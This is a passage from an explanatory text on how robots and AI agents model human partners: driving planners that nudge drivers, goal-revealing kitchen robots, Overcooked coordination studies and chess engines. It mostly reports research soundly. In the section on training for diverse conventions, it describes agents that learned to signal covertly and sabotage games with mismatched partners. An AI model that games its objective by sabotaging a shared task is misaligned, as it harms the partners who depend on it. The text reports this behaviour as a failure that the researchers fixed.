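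The car's possible plans are continuous, so it can't try them all. It starts with one plan and improves it a little at a time, which requires knowing how her best response would shift if the plan shifted slightly. Sadigh and colleagues get this from the fact that, at her best response, a tiny change in her action gains her nothing, so the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero. It must still be zero after the car changes its plan and she adjusts. When each action is a single number, this gives:

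du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R) / (∂²R_H/∂u_H²)

A toy reward function illustrates the formula. Let d be how many metres the car has moved into her lane and s how much she slows down, in metres per second. Her reward is −s² − w(s − d)². The first term penalizes slowing, and the second penalizes slowing by less than the intrusion calls for, with w measuring how much she cares about a collision. The formula gives a slope of w/(1 + w), so for each metre the car moves over, she slows by 0.75 metres per second if w is 3, but only 0.2 if w is 0.25.

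Sadigh and colleagues learned their driver's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning rather than writing it by hand like this. In their information-gathering study, the driver model's features included staying on the road, keeping near the centre of a lane, making progress and avoiding other vehicles.

A car that plans with such a model behaves differently from one that treats human drivers as moving obstacles. On their poster, Sadigh and colleagues contrast an obstacle-avoiding car, which plans to merge behind the human driver, with a best-response car, which plans to merge ahead of her, predicting that she will brake. When the researchers rewarded the car for changing what she did, it blocked two lanes to move her into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that she would go first. The researchers hadn't programmed any signals, though a person might read the reversing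 as a polite one. Backing up made it safer for her to go, so the model predicted that she would.

They then tested the planner with people in a driving simulator. The car earned significantly more reward when it planned for the drivers' reactions than when it treated them as obstacles, and the drivers changed their behaviour as it had planned. This is good evidence that drivers respond to a car's movements in roughly the predicted direction. It's weaker evidence that they compute best responses, because any driver who tends to brake when something pulls in front of her would react in much the same way. A simulator also removes the danger, which is a large part of what a real driver weighs.

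The model makes the strong assumptions that the driver optimises perfectly, that the car knows her reward function, and that she knows the car's plan over the whole horizon before she acts. Real people are often more short-sighted. Responding to a known plan is easier for her than solving the full game, but the model still assumes she plays optimally.

### Nudging to find out

Drivers also differ, so a single reward function can't describe all of them. The information-gathering study dropped the assumption that the car knows which kind of driver it is dealing with, and had the car use its own movements to find out. Since the full POMDP was out of reach, Sadigh and colleagues added the value of information to the objective by hand. In Dragan's version, the car chooses the plan that maximises:

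R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R; θ̂)) + λ(H(b) − E[H(b′)])

The first part is the reward the car expects if its current estimate, θ̂, is right. H is entropy again, applied this time to the belief: it is 0 bits when the car is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. The bracket is therefore the expected *information gain*, the amount by which the plan should reduce the car's uncertainty on average. The number λ sets how much reward a bit of information is worth. (The original paper attaches λ to the reward instead, so a larger λ there means less probing.)

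In the lane-change example, the car's belief about the driver starts with an entropy of 0.72 bits. If she slows after a nudge, the entropy falls to 0.18 bits. If she keeps her speed, it rises to 0.89 bits, because the belief had favored her being attentive and is now less certain. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.36 bits, so a nudge is expected to reduce the entropy by 0.36 bits. If nudging reduces the reward by 1 point, the car nudges whenever λ is above about 2.8.

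In the toy model, an attentive driver and a distracted one both keep their speed when the car stays in its lane (d = 0), so the car can't tell them apart however long it watches. If it moves half a metre towards the other driver's lane, an attentive driver slows by 0.375 metres per second and a distracted one by 0.1. The car moves over because this difference helps it infer which kind of driver she is.

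Sadigh and colleagues tried this in three situations. On a highway, the car nudged into the neighbouring lane. An attentive driver would slow down, or speed up if she was aggressive, while a distracted one might carry on and get closer. With a driver behind it, the car braked slightly to see whether she braked too. At an intersection, it inched forward. In each situation, they compared this active car with a passive one that only avoided collisions and updated its belief from whatever the driver did.

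With simulated drivers, the active car had the more accurate belief every time, while the passive car sometimes mistook attentive drivers for distracted ones or the reverse. This test was fairly easy because the simulated drivers followed exactly the reward functions the car used to interpret them. The researchers also made the distracted driver by lowering the learned weights on collision avoidance, without any recordings of distracted people. A user study was therefore more informative. People drove in a simulator, either paying attention or distracted by a cellphone, and the active car again identified their state significantly more accurately than the passive one.

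A more accurate belief doesn't necessarily lead to a better trip. Sadigh and colleagues claimed only that their method improves the estimate, not that it comes closer to solving the POMDP. The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that active estimation also makes the car more efficient.

Unlike the POMDP, the information bonus rewards the car for learning about a driver whether or not the knowledge is useful. A car that is staying in its lane until the next exit has no use for its neighbour's driving style, but it receives the same λ × 0.36 for nudging her. The method also treats collision avoidance as one term in the reward, not as a hard limit, so a large enough information bonus could outweigh it. And it assumes that a person's style stays the same throughout the encounter, although a distracted driver may well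 look up when a car drifts towards her. Sadigh and colleagues note that researchers still need to find out how willing people are to let a robot probe them.

### Steering people towards revealing choices

In a shared task, a robot that acts only to learn what a person wants can set the task back. A kitchen robot that pours tomatoes into a pan to see how its partner reacts may learn a lot about her goal but ruin the smoothie she wanted. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for actions that help whatever the person's goal is and also leave her with a choice that reveals it.

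A *critical decision point* is a situation in which people with different goals would do different things next. To measure this, the robot compares the predicted action probabilities for every pair of goals and adds up the differences. Watching one move identifies the person's goal if each of four possible goals would lead to a different move, but it reveals nothing if all four would lead to the same move.

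Suppose the robot suspects that its partner is making either a parfait or oatmeal. Both need a spoon, so the robot fetches one. She then has to get sugar for the parfait or salt for the oatmeal, and either choice reveals her goal. As the robot completes the steps that many recipes share, she eventually has to take a step specific to hers.

Ghose and colleagues simulated this with 30 recipes, which took an average of 18.7 steps with no wasted moves. The robot and a simulated person took turns, and the researchers counted the extra steps.

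| Robot's method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of the task | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers the goal and helps with the likeliest one | 11.0 |

The gap is large. The researchers' explanation, that the information-gain robot committed itself early to specific ingredients, often the wrong ones, fits the flaw in the information bonus. But the rules of the simulation also favoured the new method. Neither partner could wait or repeat an action, so a robot that took the shared steps forced its partner to take different ones. A real cook could wait to see what the robot does next. Sadigh and colleagues had also designed their method for continuous driving, so its score here is for an adaptation to a very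 different problem.

The same idea worked in a competitive game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots. The seeker let the hider see it, which made the hider turn away, and then slipped out of view. The hider went back to its original route, and the seeker watched from hiding as the hider reached a place where the possible routes diverged. Over 30 trials with physical robots, the seeker caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps. It took 39 steps longer when it explored at random, and 24 longer when it chased the hider, because chasing kept triggering evasive moves that concealed where the hider had been going.

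The people in all these experiments were either simulations or one of the researchers. The method assumes that a person makes no mistakes and never changes her goal, and the robot needs a list of possible goals and of the ways people pursue them. If a person making a parfait picked up the salt by mistake, the robot would conclude that she was making oatmeal. The simulations therefore show that steering can work when the human model is right, but not how much of the advantage would remain with an ordinary cook.

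### The robot that freezes

A robot that doesn't count on people reacting in any particular way can fail in the opposite way, by finding no action safe enough to take. For example, three people, each half a metre wide, might walk towards the robot side by side, evenly spaced across a corridor 4 metres wide. If the robot's uncertainty about each person's sideways position grows by 0.3 metres per second in both directions, then two seconds ahead they could be anywhere across the corridor except in a 2.5-centimetre strip along each wall. Every path forward carries some risk of a collision, so the robot stops.

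Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), a paper on navigation in dense crowds. They argued that better predictions of each individual wouldn't solve it. Even with perfect predictions of where the three people in the corridor were heading, a robot 70 centimetres wide couldn't fit through any of the four 62.5-centimetre gaps. People get through crowds by making room for one another, and here one person would only have to move over by 7.5 centimetres. Trautman and Krause therefore had the robot predict everyone's movements jointly, including how people would adjust to the robot.

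Robots that plan with logical rules instead of probabilities have the same difficulty. Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues note in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025) that a plan that must succeed whatever the person does is usually far too restrictive, and often doesn't exist. If the robot instead assumes full cooperation, it can find a plan, but the person then has to follow a script.

In one example, a robot arm and a person take turns placing or removing blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot's goal is to fill at least four squares with no two blocks next to each other. The person wants a filled diagonal but hasn't told the robot. One arrangement would satisfy both, but if the robot keeps working toward a different one, the two can go on undoing each other's work forever.

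Gitelson and colleagues' robot adapts its strategy to what the person seems to be doing. It asks for help, for example by suggesting that she remove a certain block, only when it can't make progress otherwise. This lets them prove that the robot will eventually complete its task, provided that the person eventually does as it asks.

### The bus that didn't yield

Google's accident report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles describes a collision on 14 February 2016 between one of its self-driving cars and a public bus in Mountain View, California. The car was in the right-hand lane, preparing to turn right, when it stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. It let a few vehicles pass, then began to move back towards the centre of the lane. The test driver saw the bus approaching in the mirror and thought it would slow down or stop. About three seconds later,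 the car hit the side of the bus. The car was moving at less than 2 miles per hour and the bus at about 15, and nobody reported an injury.

In its monthly report on the project, Google explained that the car had detected the bus but predicted that the bus would yield, because the car was ahead of it. The company accepted some responsibility and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

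The prediction was reasonable, since an experienced human in the driver's seat made it too, but even a reasonable prediction may not be certain enough to act on. With the payoffs from the lane-change example, a car that is 90% sure the other driver will yield should still wait. Google's change amounts to using a different prior for each type of vehicle, which makes sense if a bus driver with standing passengers is less willing to brake. Google's two accounts describe the prediction but not the planner that used it, so the crash isn't evidence against any particular planning method.

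### Does the car presume that others will give way?

Best-response planning seems to make accidents of this kind more likely. If the driver treats the car's plan as fixed and can only brake or crash, her best response is to brake. The car will therefore predict that she'll make room, however sharply it cuts in. The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and whoever swerves loses. A player who could commit to going straight would beat any opponent who noticed the commitment and wanted to live. The model assumes that the car has made this commitment and that the driver knows it. But the real driver hasn't seen the car's plan, and she may be assuming that the car will brake.

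The model predicts that people will give way only when braking is better for them than the alternative, and a car using this best-response model reversed at the intersection to let someone else go first. Assuming that nobody will ever yield is also unsafe, because a car that can't merge may stop at the end of a slip road, which has its own dangers. The car also replans at every step, so it can pull back if the other driver doesn't brake, as long as it still has the time and room.

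Part of the objection is about courtesy as well as safety. Making her brake hard to avoid the car is inconsiderate, even if the car correctly predicts that she will. Its designers can discourage this by adding her reward, weighted by w, to the car's own, so that it maximises R_R + w·R_H. This doesn't help when the prediction is wrong, because the car then also miscalculates how much it inconveniences her.

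Probing handles wrong predictions better than a full merge does, because a nudge tests whether the other driver will make room while the car can still go back. But the car can only identify the kinds of driver its model includes. If the model includes only attentive drivers who make room and distracted drivers who don't, a bus driver who is watching closely and expects the car to wait fits neither type. The car may see signs that he is paying attention and wrongly conclude that it is safe to go.

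The objection therefore seems right about a car that plans with a single known reward function and no allowance for error. Such a car gives zero probability to a driver who doesn't react, and assuming optimal play leads to the same mistake in goal inference. The objection is much less persuasive against a car that always assigns some probability to a driver not yielding, for whatever reason. In the lane-change example, a 6% chance of that is enough to make the car merge behind her. A robot can also keep a wider margin when its recent predictions have been poor. The right percentage on a real road depends on how drivers behave, and neither of the 2016 studies set out to measure it.

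## Why assuming perfect play works in chess and Go but not in shared tasks

When a chess program wrongly expects its opponent to find the best reply, the opponent's weaker move hurts only the opponent and leaves the program in a better position than it had planned for. A car that makes the same mistake about people, by wrongly expecting another driver to brake, may cause a crash that hurts both of them.

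### The guarantee in zero-sum games

Chess and Go are *zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero. A program can plan for such a game by *minimax*. For each move it could make, it finds the reply that would hurt it most, and it then chooses the move whose worst reply hurts it least. If it could look ahead to the end of every possible game, this would give it an optimal strategy, π_R*. The score that this strategy secures is the *value* of the game, v:

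v = max min U(π_R, π_H)

U is the program's score, or its average score if chance plays a part. The maximum is over the program's strategies and the minimum is over its opponent's. Since v is what π_R* earns against the most damaging opponent there could be, no other opponent can push the score any lower:

U(π_R*, π_H) ≥ v for every π_H

Assuming perfect play works in chess whether the opponent is a grandmaster, a beginner or someone moving pieces at random. In a game like this, where both players see the whole board, a human mistake raises the score the program can force from that point on, so the program doesn't need a model of the person.

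A minimax strategy may still miss opportunities. In rock-paper-scissors, it picks each option a third of the time, and on average it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. A program that noticed the habit would win every round. But the minimax strategy doesn't need a model of the human to guarantee an average result no worse than v, the value of the game.

Nobody can compute the full minimax strategy for chess or Go, so programs approximate it. One common method is *self-play*, which means training an agent by having it play with copies of itself. As the copies improve, the agent faces stronger opposition, which pushes its policy towards minimax. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, ask why agents trained this way do so well against human experts in games such as Go and StarCraft, although they never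 meet a human in training. Their answer is that the games are competitive, so a person who does something unexpected and bad only helps the agent. (An approximation to minimax doesn't inherit the full guarantee, so a trained program can still have gaps that an unusual opponent finds.)

### What changes when the reward is shared

In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same reward. Some pair of policies, π_R* and π_H*, earns the highest reward possible, U*. A robot that assumes optimal play carries out its half of that pair, and the inequality now points the other way:

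U(π_R*, π_H) ≤ U* for every π_H

A chess program that assumes a perfect opponent is planning for the worst case, so it will do at least as well as it expects even if the opponent makes mistakes. When a robot assumes that its human partner will act perfectly, it is planning for the best case, and the result it expects is the most it can get.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. In each, the AI goes left or right, and then the person does. In the competitive tree, the AI wants a high score and the person wants a low one. The AI goes right, where the person's best reply would give the AI 3 points. The person makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7 instead. In the shared tree, both want a high score. The AI goes left because the person can then choose a branch worth 8 points to both. The person picks the other branch by mistake, and they get 1 point, the worst outcome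 in the tree.

In the shared tree, the AI's best choice depends on how likely the person is to make a mistake. Suppose that the person errs with probability p and that going right would have earned 5 points whatever the person did. (Both assumptions are additions to the original example.) Going left is then worth 8 − 7p on average, so it is the better choice only if p is below 3/7, or about 43%. In the competitive tree, going right is worth 3 + 4p on average, which is at least 3 for any p, so the AI can safely ignore p there.

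The AI could also plan for the worst case in shared tasks, but it would be too cautious, like the robot that froze in the corridor. In the tree above, it would go right for a guaranteed 5 points, even if the partner would make the best choice 99 times in 100.

### Equally good plans that don't fit together

A shared task can also go wrong when nobody makes a mistake, as when two people in a corridor shuffle from side to side trying to pass each other. Keeping left and keeping right are each optimal if both people do the same, but the two people block each other if they choose differently. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines *conventions* like these as arbitrary solutions to a recurring coordination problem.

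In a two-player zero-sum game, every pairing of optimal strategies gives the same result, v, the value of the game. A program that plays optimally scores at least v against any opponent, and no program can score more than v against an opponent who plays optimally. A chess program therefore doesn't need to know which optimal strategy its opponent prefers.

In shared tasks, self-play makes the problem worse, because an agent and its copies settle on the same convention and never encounter a different one. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, call this "convention overfitting". Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints about their cards. Agents that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was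 playable, which no human partner would immediately understand.

Some differences between policies are harmless. Sarkar and colleagues describe two teams in a cooking game who take different routes around the kitchen but divide the work the same way, so members could swap teams without losing anything. They use *cross-play* to measure whether conventions really conflict, pairing agents that trained separately and recording how much reward they earn together.

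Making the human model noisier, for example by lowering β in the Boltzmann model, accounts for errors but not for a different convention. Suppose a robot keeps left and models other people as keeping left with occasional slips. When someone steps to the right, the robot treats it as a slip and expects her to keep left next time. But she keeps right again, because that is her convention. The robot needs a second convention in its model, just as the robot watching the walker needed posting a letter on its list of goals.

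### The Overcooked experiments

Self-play agents have done well on teams with people in Dota and Capture the Flag, which looks like a counterexample. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the teams may have won through the agents' individual skill, with little coordination. They therefore built a task that is hard to do well without coordinating, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two players control chefs on a grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Every soup earns both players 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens:

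| Layout | Coordination problem |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players share a small space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The players have to get around a ring without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter beats carrying them around it |

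Assuming optimal play causes trouble in one situation from Asymmetric Advantages. One soup is ready, and another pot still needs an onion. The person is better placed to add onions and the AI to deliver soups, so the best plan is for her to turn back for an onion while the AI fetches a dish. But she is standing next to the dishes and the finished soup, so she will probably deliver it herself. An AI that expects optimal play keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser, and both players end up doing the same job.

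To build a human model, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together and kept about 16 games for each layout. They dropped very poor games, roughly those that scored less than one person could have managed alone, so the data come from fairly competent players. They split the games in half and trained a neural network on each half by *behaviour cloning*, which means learning to predict the action a person took in each situation. One network served as a training partner, and the other, the *proxy human*, stood in for a real person in the tests.

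They then compared several kinds of agent. One learned by self-play, and another by *population-based training*, in which three agents trained with one another and altered copies of the best regularly replaced the worst. A human-aware agent learned by playing with the clone. In most layouts, it had to begin with self-play and switch to the clone gradually, because an agent that started with a competent clone tended to let its partner do all the work. They also tested the clone itself as a player. As a "gold standard", they trained an agent directly with the proxy human it would later play with.

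The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners of their own kind, but their scores fell so far with the proxy human that they struggled to match the clone. The human-aware agent did much better and came closer to the gold standard.

Some of the fall in score was unavoidable, because the proxy human plays imperfectly and no partner could have scored as much with it as two self-play agents score together. But the gold-standard agent played with the same proxy human and scored far higher than the self-play agent did. This gap came from the self-play agent's choices, which were suited to playing with another self-play agent.

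Carroll and colleagues observed both causes of failure in the games. In Coordination Ring, people had no fixed preference for going clockwise or anticlockwise, but self-play agents usually expected one direction for any given part of the task. Because of this clash of conventions, the agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there for the person to deliver its soup, while the person was filling the bottom one. The human-aware agent learned to use both pots, and in the ring it sometimes led and sometimes followed.

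### A smaller effect with real people

Simulation gave the human-aware agent an advantage, because its training partner and the proxy human were built from the same recordings by the same method. Carroll and colleagues therefore recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one of three agents: one trained by self-play, one trained in a population, and one trained with the clone.

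The human-aware agent earned the most reward in three layouts and roughly matched the better of its rivals in the other two. The type of agent had a statistically significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-aware agent beat both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). In some layouts, a person playing with the human-aware agent outscored two people playing together.

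The difference was smaller than in simulation, though, and it depended partly on which games the researchers counted. They discarded 41 games, including many in which the person was not trying to cook and got in the agent's way, perhaps to test its limits. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = .06). Excluding them is reasonable in a study of cooperation, but a robot in a public place will meet people who get in its way.

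Carroll and colleagues guess that the gap narrowed because people adapt. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying a soup kept trying to go right and then down, even when somebody was standing in the corner in its way. People learned to stay out of that corner, which the proxy human couldn't do. The person had taken on the work of coordinating, so the reward, which measured only soups, was higher than the agent's behaviour deserved.

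Carroll and colleagues also tested how well each policy predicted what the participants did. The self-play and population policies predicted poorly and were most often confidently wrong. The researchers had to treat every predicted probability below 0.001 as 0.001 to keep the calculation from breaking down. The clones predicted people much better overall, but they were poor models in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, two layouts where the researchers say the human-aware agent also did less well.

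### A planner with the wrong human model

Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that searches for good actions instead of learning them, using the two layouts where the computation was feasible. The planner assumed an optimal partner and replanned after every step. When paired with a copy of itself, it did even better than the self-play agent. When paired with the proxy human, its score dropped drastically, apparently because it expected its partner to move optimally and the proxy was much slower. This is an example of the human-error problem, and there was little sign that the partners followed conflicting conventions.

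The other planner used a model of its partner's policy. It outperformed the planner that assumed optimality when it had the proxy human's exact policy. But it could do much worse when it had the clone's policy and played with the proxy human. The two players often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

This happened because the researchers had made the human models deterministic to keep the search manageable, so a model always took its single most likely action. The planner can then get stuck in a loop. For instance, it might wait for its partner to step aside because its model predicts that she is about to, but she stays where she is. Since nothing in the kitchen has changed, the planner makes the same prediction and waits again.

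The clone therefore helped the learning agent but left the planner stuck. The learning agent had trained with a clone that varied its actions, so it had practised responding to many of them. The planner had the same kind of information about people but treated each prediction as certain, which is also why assuming optimal play does so much harm. This evidence suggests that replacing perfect play with a more realistic model can make things worse if the robot doesn't allow for errors in that model.

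### Human models or varied partners?

Carroll and colleagues raise another explanation for their main result. The clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes an agent to a wider range of situations. That variety may be what helps, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because, if variety were enough, population training should also have made agents more robust, and it hadn't. But their population had only three members, and agents that train together on a shared task tend to end up playing alike.

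In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested the idea with a much more varied set of partners, using a method they call *Fictitious Co-Play*. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved three versions of each agent: one untrained, one from the point in training when it earned half its final reward, and one fully trained. A new agent then learned to play with all 96. These partners no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

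They also trained agents without the earlier versions of the partners, which makes it possible to separate skill from convention. The table gives the average number of soups the players delivered per simulated game.

| Partners in training | Tested with a clone of human play | Tested with unfamiliar self-play agents | Tested with an untrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and earlier versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
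| Finished versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished versions only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

An agent that had met 32 skilled partners, and whatever conventions they had learned, still delivered fewer than half as many soups with the human clone as one that had also met unskilled partners. Conventions alone can't explain a gap of that size. The agent also needed practice with partners who play badly. (The half-trained partners may have added some new conventions too, so the separation isn't perfect.)

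Next, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with the various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a clone, as in Carroll and colleagues' method. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. Removing the earlier versions of the partners again lowered the score. In layouts with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one.

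This is a serious challenge to the claim that an agent has to learn from human data, but the human model in the comparison was weak. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per layout and used half of that data to build the clone that served as a training partner, which was about a third of what Carroll and colleagues had used. Their experiment shows that varied artificial partners can beat a small amount of human data, but not how they would compare with a good human model. The agent trained with the clone still scored higher with people than an agent trained by ordinary self-play, as it had in the earlier study.

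### What should vary

Later studies have looked more closely at which differences between partners matter. Sarkar and colleagues concentrated on conventions. Their method trains agents one after another and rewards each for doing well with a copy of itself and badly with the agents before it:

J(π, π) − α · J(π, π′)

J is the expected reward of a pair, π′ is the earlier agent most compatible with the new one, and α sets how much the difference counts. Training on this objective alone encourages cheating. An agent can learn to put a plate in an odd place at the start of a game, see whether its partner responds in the agreed way, and sabotage the game if not. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by also starting some training games from positions that a mismatched pair had reached, then rewarding both players for cooperating. An agent that saw the plate untouched could no longer conclude that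 sabotage would be rewarded.

They trained a final agent on eight conventions produced this way and tested it with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, it scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 for self-play and 3.25 for an expert human partner. They then estimated which convention each person had been following. For 20 of the 25, the most common was the convention that self-play finds by itself.

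Self-play probably fails more because people follow conventions loosely than because they don't share the convention it learns. Most people in the study leaned towards its convention, yet it had the lowest score of the four agents. Nobody followed a convention perfectly, and only 47% of the situations clearly fitted any one convention. However, the researchers took these measurements while people were playing with the adaptive agent, so some of them may have been adapting to it.

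Yu and colleagues point out that people may differ not only in skill and convention but also in wanting something other than what the game rewards. One of their kitchens accepts onion soup and tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner that Fictitious Co-Play produced learned to make only onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with those partners adds an onion to her pot, which makes the soup worthless.

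Their alternative uses training partners with hidden reward functions. Each function assigns random weights to events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the partner plays to maximise the weighted total. Half of the final 36 partners had hidden rewards, and the rest pursued the game's own reward. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, the resulting agent earned 278 points, while agents trained with the three rival methods earned between 16 and 23.

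The researchers wrote that script to test the weakness they wanted to fix, so the results with people are more informative. They recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five layouts. In two of the simpler kitchens, all the methods scored about the same. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with hidden rewards did significantly better. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, it averaged 383 points against 317 to 324 for the others, mainly because it used a middle pot that they tended to ignore. It was also the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a person's half-finished tomato soup. Varied preferences seem to matter most when the task lets people express them.

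### Varying the kitchen as well

Almost all of this work trains and tests agents in the same few kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones that people use. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that Jha and colleagues confirmed part of this in 2025 by finding that self-play across many generated layouts produced an agent that worked well with unfamiliar people.

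Zhang and colleagues combined both kinds of variety. They trained self-play partners on a large range of generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and then trained a new agent with those partners in varied kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends on what its partner does, so it had to learn something about the partner to predict well.

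Zhang and colleagues found that varied layouts weren't enough in a simpler task, where two players must meet at the same spot to earn a reward. An agent trained by self-play on many layouts handled new locations, but when its partner was also new, it earned only about half as much as the agent Zhang and colleagues had built. Agents trained separately had still formed different conventions.

Seventy-three people then played Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit once with each of six agents. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, which included Fictitious Co-Play, Sarkar and colleagues' agent and one trained by self-play on many layouts. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained on the test layouts, although the single-kitchen agents had.

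The varied kitchens and the prediction task probably both contributed to this win. Removing the prediction task lowered scores when separately trained agents played together in simulation. More varied partners don't explain the win. On the researchers' measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, their partners were about as varied as those of Fictitious Co-Play (0.30 and 0.31) and less varied than those of Sarkar and colleagues' method (0.43).

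The agent also learned something that resembles a human model. Zhang and colleagues could read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal activity, and with human partners this estimate loosely matched how much experience they said they had with the game. The estimate seems to affect the agent's choices. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion and can take it to a nearer pot that needs two more onions or a farther one that needs only one. It tends to use the nearer pot if its partner is skilled, relying on the partner to bring the last onion, but if the partner is less skilled, it tends to complete the soup in the farther pot by itself. It had learned to make roughly the calculation from the shared game tree, where the right choice depends on how likely the partner is to do her part.

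### How far the rival explanation goes

The evidence supports much of the rival explanation. In these kitchens, agents can learn to work with people without recordings of human play, as long as their training partners differ enough in the right ways. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a smaller study with 40 participants, also reports that training with varied, suboptimal partners helped agents coordinate with humans. These results still don't justify assuming optimal play, because nearly every successful method here prepared the agent for partners who are unskilled, unconventional or pursuing a different goal.

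Choosing how the partners should vary requires an assumption about people. Strouse and colleagues assumed that people differ in skill and convention, and their agent put onions in tomato soup. Yu and colleagues avoided this mistake because they expected people to have their own preferences, but they had to decide by hand which events those preferences might concern. In effect, the designers built a human model into the set of partners instead of into the agent.

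Human data can also show how common each kind of person is, which a variety of simulated partners can't. An agent that has trained equally with partners who keep left and partners who keep right can only guess which side a stranger in a corridor will take. A few hours of recordings would show which side people in that building use. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) tries to combine the benefits of variety and human data by training a model on simulated partners and then adjusting it with a small amount of human play. Zhang and colleagues' study with people didn't include any agent trained on human data, so it doesn't show whether such data would have improved the best agent.

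In all these experiments, the game also defines success for the agent by awarding points for soup. Strouse and colleagues note that their method needs a known, fixed reward function and isn't designed to infer what people want in general. They expect the agent to be a poor partner if the score poorly reflects how people approach the task.

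## Where assuming perfect play fails even in chess and Go

The minimax guarantee stops a program from scoring below v, the value of the game, but it doesn't help it choose between moves that have the same value. This matters most when the program is losing. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman discussed an example in a forum thread, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). Black could give up a rook or allow White a checkmate starting with a sacrifice. Both moves lose against perfect play, so minimax scores both as −1. Kaufman recommended allowing the checkmate, because even a grandmaster might miss the sacrifice, whereas winning with an extra rook is much easier.

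A program needs a model of human play to reach that conclusion. Suppose White would find the sacrifice 60% of the time, would win with the extra rook 98% of the time, and would draw in all other cases. If a loss counts as −1 and a draw as 0, allowing the checkmate is worth −0.6 to Black and giving up the rook is worth −0.98.

### An opponent who searches like the engine

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's 2017 program, learned chess by self-play, and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero uses the same approach. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The engine then explores possible continuations with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of positions one visit at a time. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, a preprint by an independent researcher, sets out the rule. In each position s, the search follows the move a with the highest value of:

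Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of the lines explored after that move, and P is the probability the network gives the move before any search. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the move there, and c is a constant. The search first tries moves with a high P. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the search concentrates on the moves with the best results.

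The search uses the same rule and network on the opponent's turns as on the engine's own, but scores results from the opponent's side. The engine therefore models a human opponent as a copy of itself, and giving it more time to search makes the modeled opponent stronger too.

The copy isn't a perfect player either. In one position from Joshi's experiments, the network's first estimate for White was 0.004, almost exactly level, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A deeper search lowered the estimate to −0.82. Errors like this seldom save a human opponent from losing an ordinary game, because the engine is much stronger overall.

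### Starting without a piece

In *odds chess*, the stronger player starts without a piece, such as a knight, a rook or the queen. An engine that starts without its queen will lose to perfect play whatever it does, so it has to choose moves by how likely the opponent is to make a mistake.

Leela's developers first did this with *contempt*, a setting that tells the engine how much weaker its opponent is. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the engine uses the assumed rating gap to adjust its estimates of the chances of a win, draw or loss. For knight odds, the developers suggested a gap of 250 points. (These are Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, in which a 400-point lead predicts about ten points scored for every one conceded.)

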